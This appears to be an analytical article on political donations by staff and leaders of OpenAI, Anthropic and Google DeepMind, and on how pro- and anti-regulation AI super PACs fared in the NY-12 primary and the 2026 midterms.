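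Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* gives a third, larger total for an earlier period: more than $300,000 in 162 donations from OpenAI employees by the end of March 2026. "Hard money" means donations made directly to campaigns, which the candidate controls. The early-June OpenAI page showed only about $104,000, so roughly $200,000 seems to have gone to campaigns that Transformer's tracker doesn't follow.

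A tracker built around AI politics will mostly include gifts that concern AI politics. It largely omits OpenAI staff who gave to a senator because of abortion or taxes, and the published figures don't show where most of that other money went. So the gifts to Bores and Wiener may have been a minority of what OpenAI staff gave to candidates in that period.

The focus on those two men probably came from outside OpenAI. Transformer notes that many of the largest donors seem to work on AI safety, and suggests that they may have been influenced by effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good. Posts on LessWrong, an online forum popular with that movement, urged readers to support both candidates. *Consider donating to AI safety champion Scott Wiener*, posted the day Wiener announced his campaign in October 2025, estimated that a gift that day was 75%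 as good as a gift to Bores on his own launch day. Its author had already given Wiener the $7,000 maximum. Readers at competing companies could follow the same advice without being in contact.

### Anthropic: staff and chief executive on the same side

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million to Public First's lead super PAC on 4 May 2026. Baeza Garcia (2026) first reported the gift on 16 July, in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*. The money was his own, separate from the $20 million that Anthropic had given to the network's non-profit.

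Five employees gave the same super PAC a total of about $2.15 million, according to the itemized gifts in Citation Needed's database. Peter Lofgren gave $999,900, Shauna Kravec $500,000, Jan Leike $400,000, Nicholas Joseph $250,000 and Adam Jermyn $5,000. The four largest gifts arrived between 8 and 11 June, about two weeks before the New York primary. The donors may have responded to a shared appeal, or each may have noticed the date of the election. Pre-primary reports covered money received up to 3 June, so no routine report showed these four gifts to voters until July.

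Anthropic employees also gave more to candidates than OpenAI employees did. Mission Local found that 45 of them had given a total of $254,000 to Bores and 34 had given a total of about $200,000 to Wiener. Transformer calculated that by the end of March the average Anthropic donor had given more than $12,500 across all campaigns. The median was $6,500, so a few people who gave large sums across many candidates had raised the average. The largest donor had given more than $146,000.

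| January 2025 to June 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's super PAC gifts | Greg and Anna Brockman: $25 million to Leading the Future, $25 million to MAGA Inc. | Dario Amodei: $1 million to Public First | None in Mission Local's analysis |
| Staff gifts to super PACs favoring stricter AI rules | $405,000 from 2 people | About $2.94 million from 6 people | $250,000 from 1 person |
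| Staff gifts to Bores | $86,000 from 16 people | $254,000 from 45 people | No separate figure |
| Staff gifts to Wiener | $93,000 from 17 people | About $200,000 from 34 people | About $19,000 from 4 people |
| Largest staff donor's share | About 71% of the staff gifts above | About 29% of the staff gifts above | About 78% of all federal gifts found |

The table shows the contrast behind Mission Local's headline. Amodei and the largest Anthropic donors funded the same super PAC, which helped Bores, the candidate that the smaller donors supported directly. At OpenAI, the president funded a network that spent millions against Bores, while the best-known staff donors gave money to help him. Far more OpenAI donors on record gave to support stricter rules than to oppose them, but most of the money went to the opposing side, since the staff gifts in the table equal about 1% of the Brockmans' $50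 million.

However, Mission Local's description of Anthropic's workers and executives as "in lockstep" is too strong. In *Anthropic's Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand* (2026), the journalist Alex Shultz traced the donations of Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder whose earlier recorded gifts had gone to Democrats. Brown's wife, Michelle Valentine, began giving to Republicans in April 2026, while Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon. A week after that article, Shultz reported in *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes* (2026) that Brown had given $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC with no particular focus on AI.

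Shultz sees the change as a convenient way to improve Anthropic's standing with the Trump administration. The timing fits that explanation but doesn't rule out a real change of mind. At least one of Anthropic's founders was spending his money quite differently from Amodei.

Some gifts to Republicans were consistent with Amodei's position, so the recipient's party alone is a poor guide to a donor's view of AI rules. In April, Axios reported that a few employees of Anthropic and the software company Adobe had each given between $1,000 and $100,000 to Defending Our Values, Public First's Republican affiliate.

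Anthropic also set up a political committee for staff donations, AnthroPAC, which OpenAI says it has not done. AnthroPAC had raised $119,019 from employees by late May but had not yet chosen any candidates. An Anthropic spokesperson told Transformer that employees who make personal donations do so "as private citizens", and OpenAI says much the same of its own staff.

### Google DeepMind: mostly one engineer

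Mission Local found that employees of Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, gave at least $320,000 to federal races over the same period. Kate Woolverton, a software engineer, gave $250,000 of it to Public First. The other known donations total about $70,000, so the $320,000 total is a poor guide to giving by DeepMind's staff in general.

Turner told Mission Local that he gave partly because no US law requires AI laboratories to report cybersecurity incidents to the federal government. He thought Congress and the public should know when a company's systems escape its control. His aim is narrower than Cerón Uribe's, and a disclosure law could meet it. Turner resigned in July over DeepMind's AI contract with the Pentagon, so his giving and his resignation may both reflect a wider disagreement with how companies handle AI.

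It is hard to say whether DeepMind's staff and leaders agree, because Mission Local lists no political gifts by the laboratory's leaders. Transformer's Google page is broader, and shows several senior Google executives giving $3,500 each to Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, while other employees favored Wiener, Bores and a Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan. Google has many political interests, and the filings do not show that these executives had AI in mind.

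### What employer-based data leave out

Woolverton appears as a DeepMind employee in Mission Local's analysis and as a Google employee on Transformer's page. Both descriptions are true, but the choice determines whether $250,000 is counted under DeepMind or Google. Someone at DeepMind who writes only "Google" on the form may be left out of a count of DeepMind staff.

Donors and committees also make mistakes in filings. Transformer found that filings for $17,500 in donations listed one donor's employer as OpenAI, although the donor had left for Anthropic in 2024. That money belongs in Anthropic's total, and it is up to 6% of the $300,000 Transformer counted for OpenAI. Small differences between published totals therefore deserve little weight. In early June, two pages of Transformer's own tracker gave different totals for OpenAI employees' gifts to Bores, $50,000 and $57,500.

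Leaving out small gifts affects the count of donors more than the total given. In 2010, gifts too small for the FEC to list individually made up 21% of what individual donors gave nationally. The share is probably lower among AI researchers, since the median gift from an Anthropic employee was $3,500. But if 200 OpenAI employees had each given Bores $50, they would have outnumbered the listed donors many times over while adding only $10,000 to the total, and the filings might not have named any of them.

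Federal records also omit gifts of any size to state campaigns. Beale (2026), in *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns*, used state records to find gifts made while Massachusetts legislators were considering AI safety rules. No comparable count exists for OpenAI staff across the states, although much of the dispute over AI rules concerns state law. Gifts to 501(c)(4) non-profits are also missing from the federal records. Brad Carson of Public First has said his group received money from employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

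The data are weakest as evidence of what the other employees think. An OpenAI engineer who agreed with Leading the Future had little reason to give it $5,000, because Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz had already given it tens of millions. An engineer who wanted stricter rules had more reason to donate, because the groups supporting regulation had far less money. Even if the staff were evenly divided, more of the donations would probably come from people who favored regulation. The record can show that some OpenAI employees are committed to regulation, but not what share of the staff supports it.

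### Do employees usually give as their chief executive does?

The split at OpenAI is unusual if employees normally follow the person at the top. Babenko, Fedaseyeu and Zhang (2017), in *Do CEOs Affect Employees’ Political Choices?*, tested this with FEC records for companies in the S&P 1500, an index of US public companies, between 1999 and 2014. They found that employees gave about three times as much to candidates their chief executive supported as to other candidates, after allowing for differences between firms, candidates and election cycles. In 2012, for instance, Barack Obama raised three times as much from employees of firms whose chief executives had given to him as from employees of firms whose chief executives had given to Mitt Romney, Babenko (2016) writes in *Do CEOs Affect Employee Political Choices?*

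An oil company's chief executive and its engineers may support the same candidate because that candidate is good for oil, not because the chief executive influenced the engineers. So Babenko and her colleagues studied companies that changed chief executives. If the new one supported different candidates, employees tended to redirect their own donations. This also happened when the old chief executive had retired or died, which was unlikely to result from a political shift within the company.

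The researchers also estimated that the effect was about five times as large at companies that spent more than $2,000 per election urging employees to support or oppose a candidate, a cost companies must report to the FEC. At the coal company Murray Energy, 95.5% of the money employees gave to candidates the chief executive favored arrived within a week of his appeals. The researchers could not tell whether employees in general were persuaded, informed or afraid.

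OpenAI looks like an exception, but a less clear one than it first appears, because the study measured the influence of chief executives and Brockman is the company's president. There is also a small piece of evidence that staff and the chief executive agreed. Mission Local found that OpenAI employees gave $18,000 to Senator Mark Warner, who introduced a bill on AI security this year and also received $7,000 from Sam Altman.

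There is also no report of Brockman or Altman asking employees to support a candidate. In a February memo, Chris Lehane told staff they could back whomever they liked, so the condition under which the study found the strongest influence was apparently missing. The finding is also an average across large public companies, so employees at some firms may disagree with the boss, and a young private company full of AI researchers is not typical of the sample.

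Anthropic fits the pattern better, but probably not mainly because of Amodei's influence. His employees had given Bores $186,000, according to filings available in early June. Those filings mostly covered money received by 31 March, and Amodei made his own gift in May. The employees could still have been following the company's $20 million donation in February. But a simpler explanation is that Amodei and his staff already agreed about politics before any of them donated. He and six other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic because they thought OpenAI had become reckless, and many people who share that view have since chosen to work there.

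Zhao Li's point about bargaining power helps explain why some OpenAI employees were willing to oppose Brockman openly. "The employees at OpenAI are not blindly following what their employers are doing," Li told Mission Local. Part of the CEO study supports this. Babenko and her colleagues found that employees were more likely to vote in districts where chief executives were politically active, but less wealthy employees and those without a college degree accounted for almost all of that effect. Researchers at OpenAI are well paid and highly educated, have their own sources of information about AI, and can find another job quickly. Li also suggested that workers at the two companies might simply agree about AI safety, which would explain their similar donations.

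Employees whose donations clash with their chief executive's are more likely to quit, according to Fedaseyeu's summary of the final version of the study (2020). If that also happens at AI companies, each company's donors will come to resemble its leaders politically even if nobody changes their mind. Jan Leike worked on alignment at OpenAI and left after saying that the company cared more about "shiny products" than safety. His $400,000 gift to Public First now counts toward Anthropic's total.

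## What the money did in the 2026 elections

The biggest fight between the AI groups in 2026 was over a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Representative Jerry Nadler was retiring from New York's 12th congressional district, and state assembly members Alex Bores and Micah Lasher led the field to replace him. Leading the Future had made Bores its first target because of his work on the RAISE Act, while the groups that OpenAI employees funded supported him.

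Bores lost the NY-12 Democratic primary to Micah Lasher on 23 June. PoliticsNY's *Micah Lasher wins NY-12 Democratic primary to succeed longtime Rep. Jerry Nadler* (2026) put Lasher at 39.04% and Bores at 35.01%, with 94% of ballot scanners reporting. Jack Schlossberg, a member of the Kennedy family, came third with 10.79%. The count was unofficial, but Lasher still led Bores by about four points when 98% of scanners had reported.

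### The money for and against Bores

Outside groups spent about $27 million on the race, more than $19 million of it to help Bores.

| Group | Position | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, through Think Big | Against Bores | About $8.2 million |
| Public First, through Jobs and Democracy PAC | For Bores | $13 million to $15 million |
| Dream NYC | For Bores | About $2.48 million |
| Guardrails Alliance | For Bores | Nearly $300,000 |

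The figure for Think Big comes from Hashim and Irwin, and the one for Guardrails Alliance comes from Mission Local. Public First spent $15 million, which brings the total for these four groups to about $26 million, so smaller committees would have to account for the rest.

Guardrails Alliance launched five days before the vote. It began by buying $250,000 of advertising for Bores, according to *New Super PAC Sparks Civil War Over AI Regulation*. That purchase was most of what it spent on him, and its total was about 1% of all the outside money in the race and less than 2% of the money on Bores's side.

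OpenAI employees' share was also small. Their $405,000 in reported gifts to Dream NYC and Guardrails Alliance would have paid for about 2% of the outside campaign for Bores, even if the two committees had spent all of it on him. The Brockmans, OpenAI's president and his wife, had supplied a third of Leading the Future's receipts, so their share of the $8.2 million it spent on the race was roughly $2.7 million, more than six times the employees' total.

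### Why the published totals differ

Reports put the spending against Bores at $6 million to $8.2 million, and Public First's spending for him at $10.8 million to $15 million. Much of the variation comes from when the spending was counted. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), a tracker built from public filings, recorded the two networks' spending as it rose.

| Date of entry | Think Big, against | Jobs and Democracy, for | Both |
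|---|---|---|---|
| 5 June | $6.3 million | $3.5 million | $9.8 million |
| 13 June | $6.8 million | $5.7 million | $12.5 million |
| 17 June | $7.8 million | $6.9 million | $14.7 million |
| 22 June | $8.1 million | $10.8 million | $18.9 million |

John O'Farrell's figure of $6 million, published in the second week of June, was about right when he wrote it, but the actual figure had risen to about $8 million by the day before the vote.

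Totals also differ because they cover different groups. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) counts $21.3 million spent for and against Bores by the Leading the Future and Public First networks, excluding Dream NYC and Guardrails Alliance. Subtracting Think Big's $8.2 million leaves about $13 million for Public First, which matches the text of Mission Local's article. But Mission Local's graphic shows $15 million, and *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives the same figure. Late or amended filings may explain the gap.

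The tracker's headline figure of $18.9 million, described as the most spent "to target a single candidate", combines spending for and against Bores. More than half of it supported him, so the total is more than twice the amount spent against him.

The final sums also overstate Bores's advantage, because for most of the campaign AI-industry groups had spent more against him than AI-safety groups had spent for him. Think Big had spent $2.4 million against him by 27 March, while Jobs and Democracy had spent about $745,000 for him by 10 April. Public First did not overtake Think Big until the last week, and about two-thirds of the $10.8 million came after 5 June. Advertising bought that late competes with everyone else's and reaches some voters who have already decided.

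### What the advertisements were about

Leading the Future's advertisements mostly attacked Bores over his past work for Palantir, a data-analysis company whose customers include U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement. This made sense in a Manhattan Democratic primary, where voters dislike immigration enforcement but don't object to an AI safety law. It was also odd, because Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale is one of the network's backers.

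*Consider supporting Alex Bores*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that the network avoided the subject of AI because its real position was "wildly unpopular". The post quoted a Bores campaign message saying that Leading the Future had pledged $10 million to defeat him and that its founders wanted to "make an example" of him. The campaign had a strong incentive to play up the threat because it was raising support, but the spending came fairly close to the pledge, and the advertisements' content fits the post's explanation.

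Supporters of Bores cited the same job, at Palantir, as a reason to elect him. Shaunna Thomas of Guardrails Alliance told The American Prospect that it mattered because he understands the technology behind AI and can use that knowledge to write rules. Voters who heard both sides mostly heard an argument about whether his past employer made him suspect or qualified. Very little of it was about what a frontier developer should have to do before releasing a model, so the result doesn't show what voters thought of the RAISE Act.

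### Did the industry win in New York?

City &amp; State (2026), a New York politics magazine, listed OpenAI among the night's winners, alongside Lasher, former mayor Michael Bloomberg and the West Side of Manhattan. Leading the Future did get the result it had paid for, but the listing describes OpenAI only loosely. The company had given nothing, its president had funded the attack, and some of its employees had funded the defense.

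The result was a failure for the network if it wanted one fewer supporter of AI rules in Congress. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, according to Stan, and by October he had endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Hashim and Irwin called this "hardly a win for Leading the Future". The seat would probably have gone to a supporter of regulation either way, although Bores had written an AI law and Lasher had not specialized in the subject.

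If the aim was to frighten other legislators, Lasher's views matter much less. A state politician considering an AI bill could still see that the best-known author of one had faced an $8 million campaign and lost, but also that supporters had spent more than $19 million defending him, that he lost by only about four points, and that the winner felt free to take up his issue.

It is harder to say whether the $8.2 million defeated Bores. He would have won if just over 2% of voters had switched to him from Lasher, and a large attack campaign could plausibly have moved that many. But the spending might also have helped him. According to Bot Mutiny, Bores thought it had made AI a more prominent issue, and as the losing candidate he had little reason to speak well of it.

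If the network had kept Think Big out of the race and nothing else had changed, Bores would probably have done better. But Public First exists to counter Leading the Future, and it would surely have spent less on him if nobody had attacked him. He would then have been one assembly member among several candidates, with much less national press attention, and it isn't clear that he would have won.

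Lasher also had advantages unrelated to AI. Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026) described him as a longtime member of the Democratic establishment who presented himself as the most experienced candidate. He had endorsements from Nadler, who was giving up the seat, and from Governor Kathy Hochul, his former boss. Lasher and his rival represented opposite sides of Central Park, and Lasher's West Side was Nadler's traditional base. Those endorsements are enough to explain a four-point win without any effect from a super PAC.

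Guardrails Alliance advertised for five days in a race that drew about ninety times as much outside money as it spent. Bores, whom it supported, still lost, so the ads did not change who won. They are also unlikely to have changed the margin by much.

The primary helped the AI safety groups raise money. Public First Action received a $20 million surge in donations in late June, in the days around the vote, and its organizers told Axios that this reflected a backlash against industry spending. A single large gift could produce a surge of that size, and the organizers had an interest in describing it as a movement. Still, the donors apparently did not think Bores's defeat proved that the cause was hopeless.

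### The October campaign

Guardrails Alliance announced its first general-election advertising on 7 October. It would spend a total of $1.2 million against Jimmy Gomez in California's 34th district, Aaron Flint in Montana's 1st and Jay Feely in Arizona's 1st, all of whom Leading the Future had backed. According to Curi, the $1.2 million was for digital, YouTube and streaming television advertisements. The committee later added two more targets, Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Senator Jon Husted in Ohio.

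All five lost, as Gage reported in her guide to AI politics.

| Race | Candidate Guardrails Alliance opposed | Winner | When it joined the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's 34th | Jimmy Gomez, Democratic incumbent | Angela Gonzales-Torres, Democrat | 7 October |
| Montana's 1st | Aaron Flint, Republican | Sam Forstag, Democrat | 7 October |
| Arizona's 1st | Jay Feely, Republican | Amish Shah, Democrat | 7 October |
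| North Carolina's 1st | Laurie Buckhout, Republican | Don Davis, Democratic incumbent | After 7 October |
| Ohio Senate, special election | Jon Husted, Republican incumbent | Sherrod Brown, Democrat | After 7 October |

The Montana and Arizona seats were open and had been Republican, according to Roll Call's *Key midterm election results* (2026). Forstag is a former union leader who fought wildfires as a smokejumper, and Flint is a conservative talk-radio host. Shah is a former state legislator, and Feely is a former National Football League kicker.

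Cerón Uribe had directly supported two other winners, Scott Wiener in California's 11th district, in San Francisco, and Manny Rutinel in Colorado's 8th. Both had far larger backers than OpenAI's staff. In October alone, Public First gave another $3 million to a super PAC supporting Wiener, about 32 times what the 17 OpenAI employees had given his campaign by June. Earlier in the year, Public First Action had given $500,000 to Abundant Future, a super PAC that spent $621,000 against Saikat Chakrabarti, one of Wiener's rivals.

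Of the four politicians most closely tied to this money during the year, only Bores lost. (The fourth was Gonzales-Torres, who benefited from the attack on Gomez.) Wins are a poor measure of influence, though, because donors often choose people who are likely to win anyway.

### The objection to opposing Democrats

The choice of Gomez angered some Democrats. BOLD PAC, the campaign arm of the Congressional Hispanic Caucus, and other Democrats objected that a group favoring regulation could help its opponents by attacking Democrats. Most votes for strict AI rules were likely to come from Democrats, and a weakened Democrat may lose to a Republican who prefers fewer rules. Even a Democrat who has accepted industry help is usually more likely to vote for regulation than the Republican who would replace him.

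Thomas's strategy is deterrence, which would fail if Guardrails Alliance spared one party. After the election her group said, "Our goal is to make AI money politically toxic." If Guardrails Alliance attacked only Republicans, any Democrat could accept help from Leading the Future without risk, and that network already had a separate affiliate for supporting Democrats.

BOLD PAC's warning did not apply to the Gomez race itself, because attacking Gomez could not help a Republican win the seat. California puts the two candidates with the most primary votes on the November ballot regardless of party, and in the 34th district both were Democrats.

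The objection still holds in a weaker form, because Leading the Future also backed some candidates who favored AI rules. Replacing Gomez therefore helps the cause only if Gonzales-Torres votes for stronger rules than he would have. She had campaigned on housing, immigration, healthcare and opposition to war, according to *AIPAC-Funded House Dem Loses to DSA-Backed Challenger in California* (Walker, 2026). Guardrails Alliance also could not use the money it spent on this safe Democratic seat against a Republican in a close race.

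The warning would have applied strongly in Florida's 25th district, where Leading the Future supported Representative Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat. Guardrails Alliance stayed out, but Public First, the pro-safeguards network that works with both parties, backed his Republican opponent, Scott Singer. Moskowitz won, so Public First's choice did no damage. Still, BOLD PAC should worry about races like this one.

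### Five defeats in a Democratic landslide

Gage counted eleven defeats among the eleven targets of Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, a newer super PAC that also opposed candidates with industry ties. Husted was on both lists, so the two groups opposed ten different candidates. Gage warned that most of them were Republicans in a very good year for Democrats, which makes the effect of the money hard to separate from the national result.

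By 12 November, Democrats had taken 44 House seats and eight Senate seats from Republicans and had lost three House seats to them, according to Roll Call. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) called the result, by some measures, the party's best since Watergate. Democrats won Senate races in Kansas, Texas and South Carolina, and none of those wins depended on a few hundred thousand dollars from a group of tech workers.

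In a year like that, it is not surprising that Guardrails Alliance's four Republican targets all lost. If each had an 85% chance of losing without the group's spending, and the races were independent, all four would lose about 52% of the time (0.85⁴). The races weren't independent, because a national swing affects all of them, and this makes four losses even more likely. The 85% is only an illustration, but the results would look much the same if the advertisements had had no effect.

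Buckhout is the clearest example. She was challenging a Democratic incumbent in a state where four Republican incumbents, including the chairman of the party's House campaign committee, lost. Advertising that started less than a month before the election is an implausible explanation for her defeat.

Industry-backed Republicans in close contests seem to have done about equally badly whether or not Guardrails Alliance spent against them. Leading the Future's largest spending on a competitive general-election race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, according to Stan. Guardrails Alliance didn't oppose her, and she lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Alliance for a Better Future, a pro-AI group that supports Republicans, spent money on Senate candidates in Maine, Michigan and Iowa. Guardrails Alliance didn't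 oppose them either, and all three lost. This comparison includes only four candidates whom Guardrails Alliance didn't oppose, all in Senate races, which differ from House races.

Republicans with support from the AI safety side fared little better. Public First's Republican candidates lost House races in Texas, Alabama and Florida, and Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska was the main exception. The network's Democrats won. Voters seem to have been choosing between the parties. If they had mainly been punishing candidates for industry money, Public First's Republicans should have done better.

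A super PAC can get a high win rate by choosing favorites. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, claimed that its candidates had won 86 of 93 races, about 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, sorted the races by how close they were and found that Fairshake's candidates had won all 74 in which they were favorites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Guardrails Alliance's 100% win rate should be discounted for the same reason, because it came partly from opposing candidates who were already in trouble.

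### How large the spending was in each race

Guardrails Alliance spent little in the Ohio Senate race compared with its opponents. The crypto industry alone spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate, according to White. Guardrails Alliance's entire October budget, which it had committed elsewhere, was $1.2 million, less than 2% of that. Tomorrow Together was also spending against Husted, as part of a $4 million campaign in several states. Brown won despite the crypto industry's spending, so there is little reason to think that a far smaller sum on the other side decided the race.

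The super PAC's money mattered more in Montana, where the industry spent modestly. The tracker shows that American Mission, Leading the Future's Republican affiliate, had spent $877,000 on Flint by 25 May, before his primary. Stan lists $590,428 for the network's general-election spending. If the sums don't overlap, American Mission spent about $1.47 million on him over the year. An even split of the October campaign would have put $400,000 into Montana, about two-thirds of the network's general-election spending, and could have offset a good part of it. That would have made the advertising visible but not necessarily decisive, because the candidates, the parties and other groups were also spending.

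The Gomez race is the most informative one for Guardrails Alliance, because a swing from Republicans to Democrats cannot explain why one Democrat beat another. But Gonzales-Torres led by 18.4 points with 74% of the vote counted, according to Walker. The advertisements could have changed the winner only by moving more than 9% of all voters from Gomez to her. About $400,000 of online and streaming advertising over a few weeks almost certainly didn't do that.

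Voters also had other reasons to reject Gomez. Earlier in the year, the House Ethics Committee had opened an investigation into sexual abuse allegations against him. The Democratic Socialists of America, which endorsed at least six winning candidates for Congress that week, backed his opponent, and Walker stresses Gomez's funding from the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC. Guardrails Alliance could reasonably say that it added to a case against an incumbent who relied on powerful donors, but it can't show that AI was a large part of that case.

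Nationally, Guardrails Alliance was a minor participant even in AI politics. On 6 November, Gage put total spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million. Guardrails Alliance is known to have spent roughly $1.5 million on Bores and its October campaign, about 2% of that total, not counting anything it spent in Ohio and North Carolina.

### Whether AI decided votes at all

Even if the advertisements had little effect, industry-backed candidates might have lost their seats over AI, and the groups that kept raising the issue could then claim some of the credit. The day after the election, Hashim concluded that AI had played a role but had probably not decided how people voted, except in some local contests and on ballot measures.

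Other reports gave AI a larger role in the results. Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centers had helped shape important races. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed the Democratic victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. An NBC exit poll that Gage cites supports these accounts, with 56% of voters calling AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote.

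An exit poll of this kind can't show that the issue changed anyone's choice. A lifelong Democrat who dislikes data centers can truthfully call them a major factor in a vote that would have been the same without them. People can also name several major factors, and the figure doesn't show which mattered most. An issue can decide an election only by moving people who would otherwise have voted differently or stayed at home.

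The local ballot measures are better evidence because voters could judge data centers without choosing a party. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 measures across ten states, which shows broad hostility to data centers, which use land, water and electricity near people's homes. The results are weaker evidence of what voters think about the frontier safety rules that concern OpenAI's researchers, since a person can vote to keep a data center out of the county and have no opinion about whether a developer should report a dangerous model to the government.

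In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) thought AI was probably connected to issues that determined votes, including the economy, corruption and a sense that government serves the wealthy. Guardrails Alliance's message about billionaires buying influence fits that description well. If it had an effect, it probably added a little to a mood that already favored Democrats, and the election returns can't isolate a contribution that small.

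### Whether the industry's money became toxic

Thomas's strategy depends on politicians believing that industry money is dangerous, whether or not Guardrails Alliance decided a race. They might believe this for the wrong reasons. For example, a member of Congress who hears that all five targets lost may not adjust for the national swing.

Leading the Future became more cautious. It and Public First together spent $50.7 million in the primaries, but shortly before the election Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent, according to Stan. In October, Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

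Campaign-finance observers told Sledge that the industry had realized how unpopular it was. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a watchdog group, said the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". This is plausible, but spending on safe seats also earns the gratitude of people who will certainly be in Congress and improves the group's record. Leading the Future may also have seen the Democratic landslide coming and decided not to waste money on Republicans who were going to lose.

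Guardrails Alliance deserves only a little of the credit for this retreat. Large donations to Leading the Future had dried up by the spring, before the committee existed, and its general-election advertising did not begin until October. The $21.3 million fight over Bores is a more likely cause. Sledge suggested that this one primary may have forced the industry to withdraw from public attention. Nearly all the money on Bores's side came from Public First and Dream NYC.

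Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the industry's super PACs less, and he thinks strong federal legislation has become much more likely, mainly because the large Democratic majorities make compromise less necessary. Leading the Future has the money to try again, and it said after the election that it was committed to "a multi-cycle effort" and that 2028 would "show who actually cares". A better test of whether its support has become toxic will be how many candidates in close races turn it down in a year when Democrats aren't winning almost everywhere.
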